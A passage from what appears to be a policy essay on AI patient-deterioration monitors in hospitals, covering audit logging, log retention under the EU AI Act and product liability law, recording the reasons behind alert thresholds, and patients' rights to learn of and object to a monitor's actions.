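| **Data seen** | Saturation 90% at 01:58, good signal; last blood pressure at 22:00 | Saturation 88% at 01:58, good signal; last blood pressure at 01:45 |
| **Estimated risk** | 7%, software version 4.2 | 11%, software version 4.2 |
| **Threshold in force** | 8% | 8% |
| **Who set it** | Named medical director, 3 March, with reasons | The same |
| **Who was asked** | Nobody | Doctor on call, already at another emergency |
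| **Time allowed** | None | 10 minutes |
| **Response** | None | Dismissed after 20 seconds, no reason given |
| **Outcome** | Died at 04:10 | Died at 04:10 |

A reviewer reading the first record would know to check whether the old blood pressure reading made the estimate too low, and one reading the second would know to ask why the page went to a doctor who couldn't come. A reviewer who knew only that a patient had died wouldn't think to ask either question.

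Many systems could miss the first record if they log only alerts, because a silent monitor produces no alert to log. Hospitals should also store estimates that fall below the threshold. An estimate every 15 minutes comes to 96 a day for each patient, which is very little data.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it mostly doesn't specify what the logs must contain. The amended text, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The FDA is more specific about software that controls insulin doses, which must store its commands, its alarms and whether anyone acknowledged them, malfunctions, and lost connections.

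Article 26 lets hospitals delete logs after six months unless the intended purpose or another law requires longer. Six months is too short for lawsuits, because the product liability directive gives a patient three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible, generally with a limit of ten years after the product went on sale. Hospitals should keep the records of serious events for at least as long as a patient can sue.

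Managers may not want to write down why they chose a threshold. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors punished companies for having weighed safety against cost, even when the analysis was sound. So a hospital that records "62 needless visits for each deterioration" takes a legal risk. But without a record of the reasons, nobody can tell a careful choice from an unexamined vendor default. A lawyer for the patient's family can also work out the ratio anyway.

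### Finding out and objecting

A patient who wakes up on a ventilator may never learn that software turned up her oxygen. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals and other users of AI to tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or assists decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain harmful decisions involving those systems. A caller could use these rights if software delayed their ambulance. The patient on the ventilator probably couldn't if her monitor is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

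European data-protection law may fill part of the gap. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a deterioration score that staff follow almost automatically, although a hospital would argue that its staff still decide. If it did apply, the patient could ask for meaningful information about how the score worked, and usually for a person to reconsider the decision. The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough to let people challenge a decision. American patients can ask a hospital for the records it uses to make decisions about them, but the hospital may dispute whether these include the monitor's logs.

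Hospitals can do more than the law requires. Within a day or two of any unilateral action, someone should tell the patient what the monitor did and why, and whom to contact if she objects. Someone who didn't set the threshold should review her objection. The review can't undo the action, so it must be able to change what happens next time. For example, if she doesn't want her brother called again, staff should remove his number that day.

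Sometimes the explanation has to wait, for example when a company has reported a planned attack and a warning would help the attacker. But the company or the police should tell a wrongly reported person once the danger has passed.

If the monitor stayed silent, the family has no alert to ask about. After any unexpected death, the hospital should therefore check what the monitor had estimated and tell the family.
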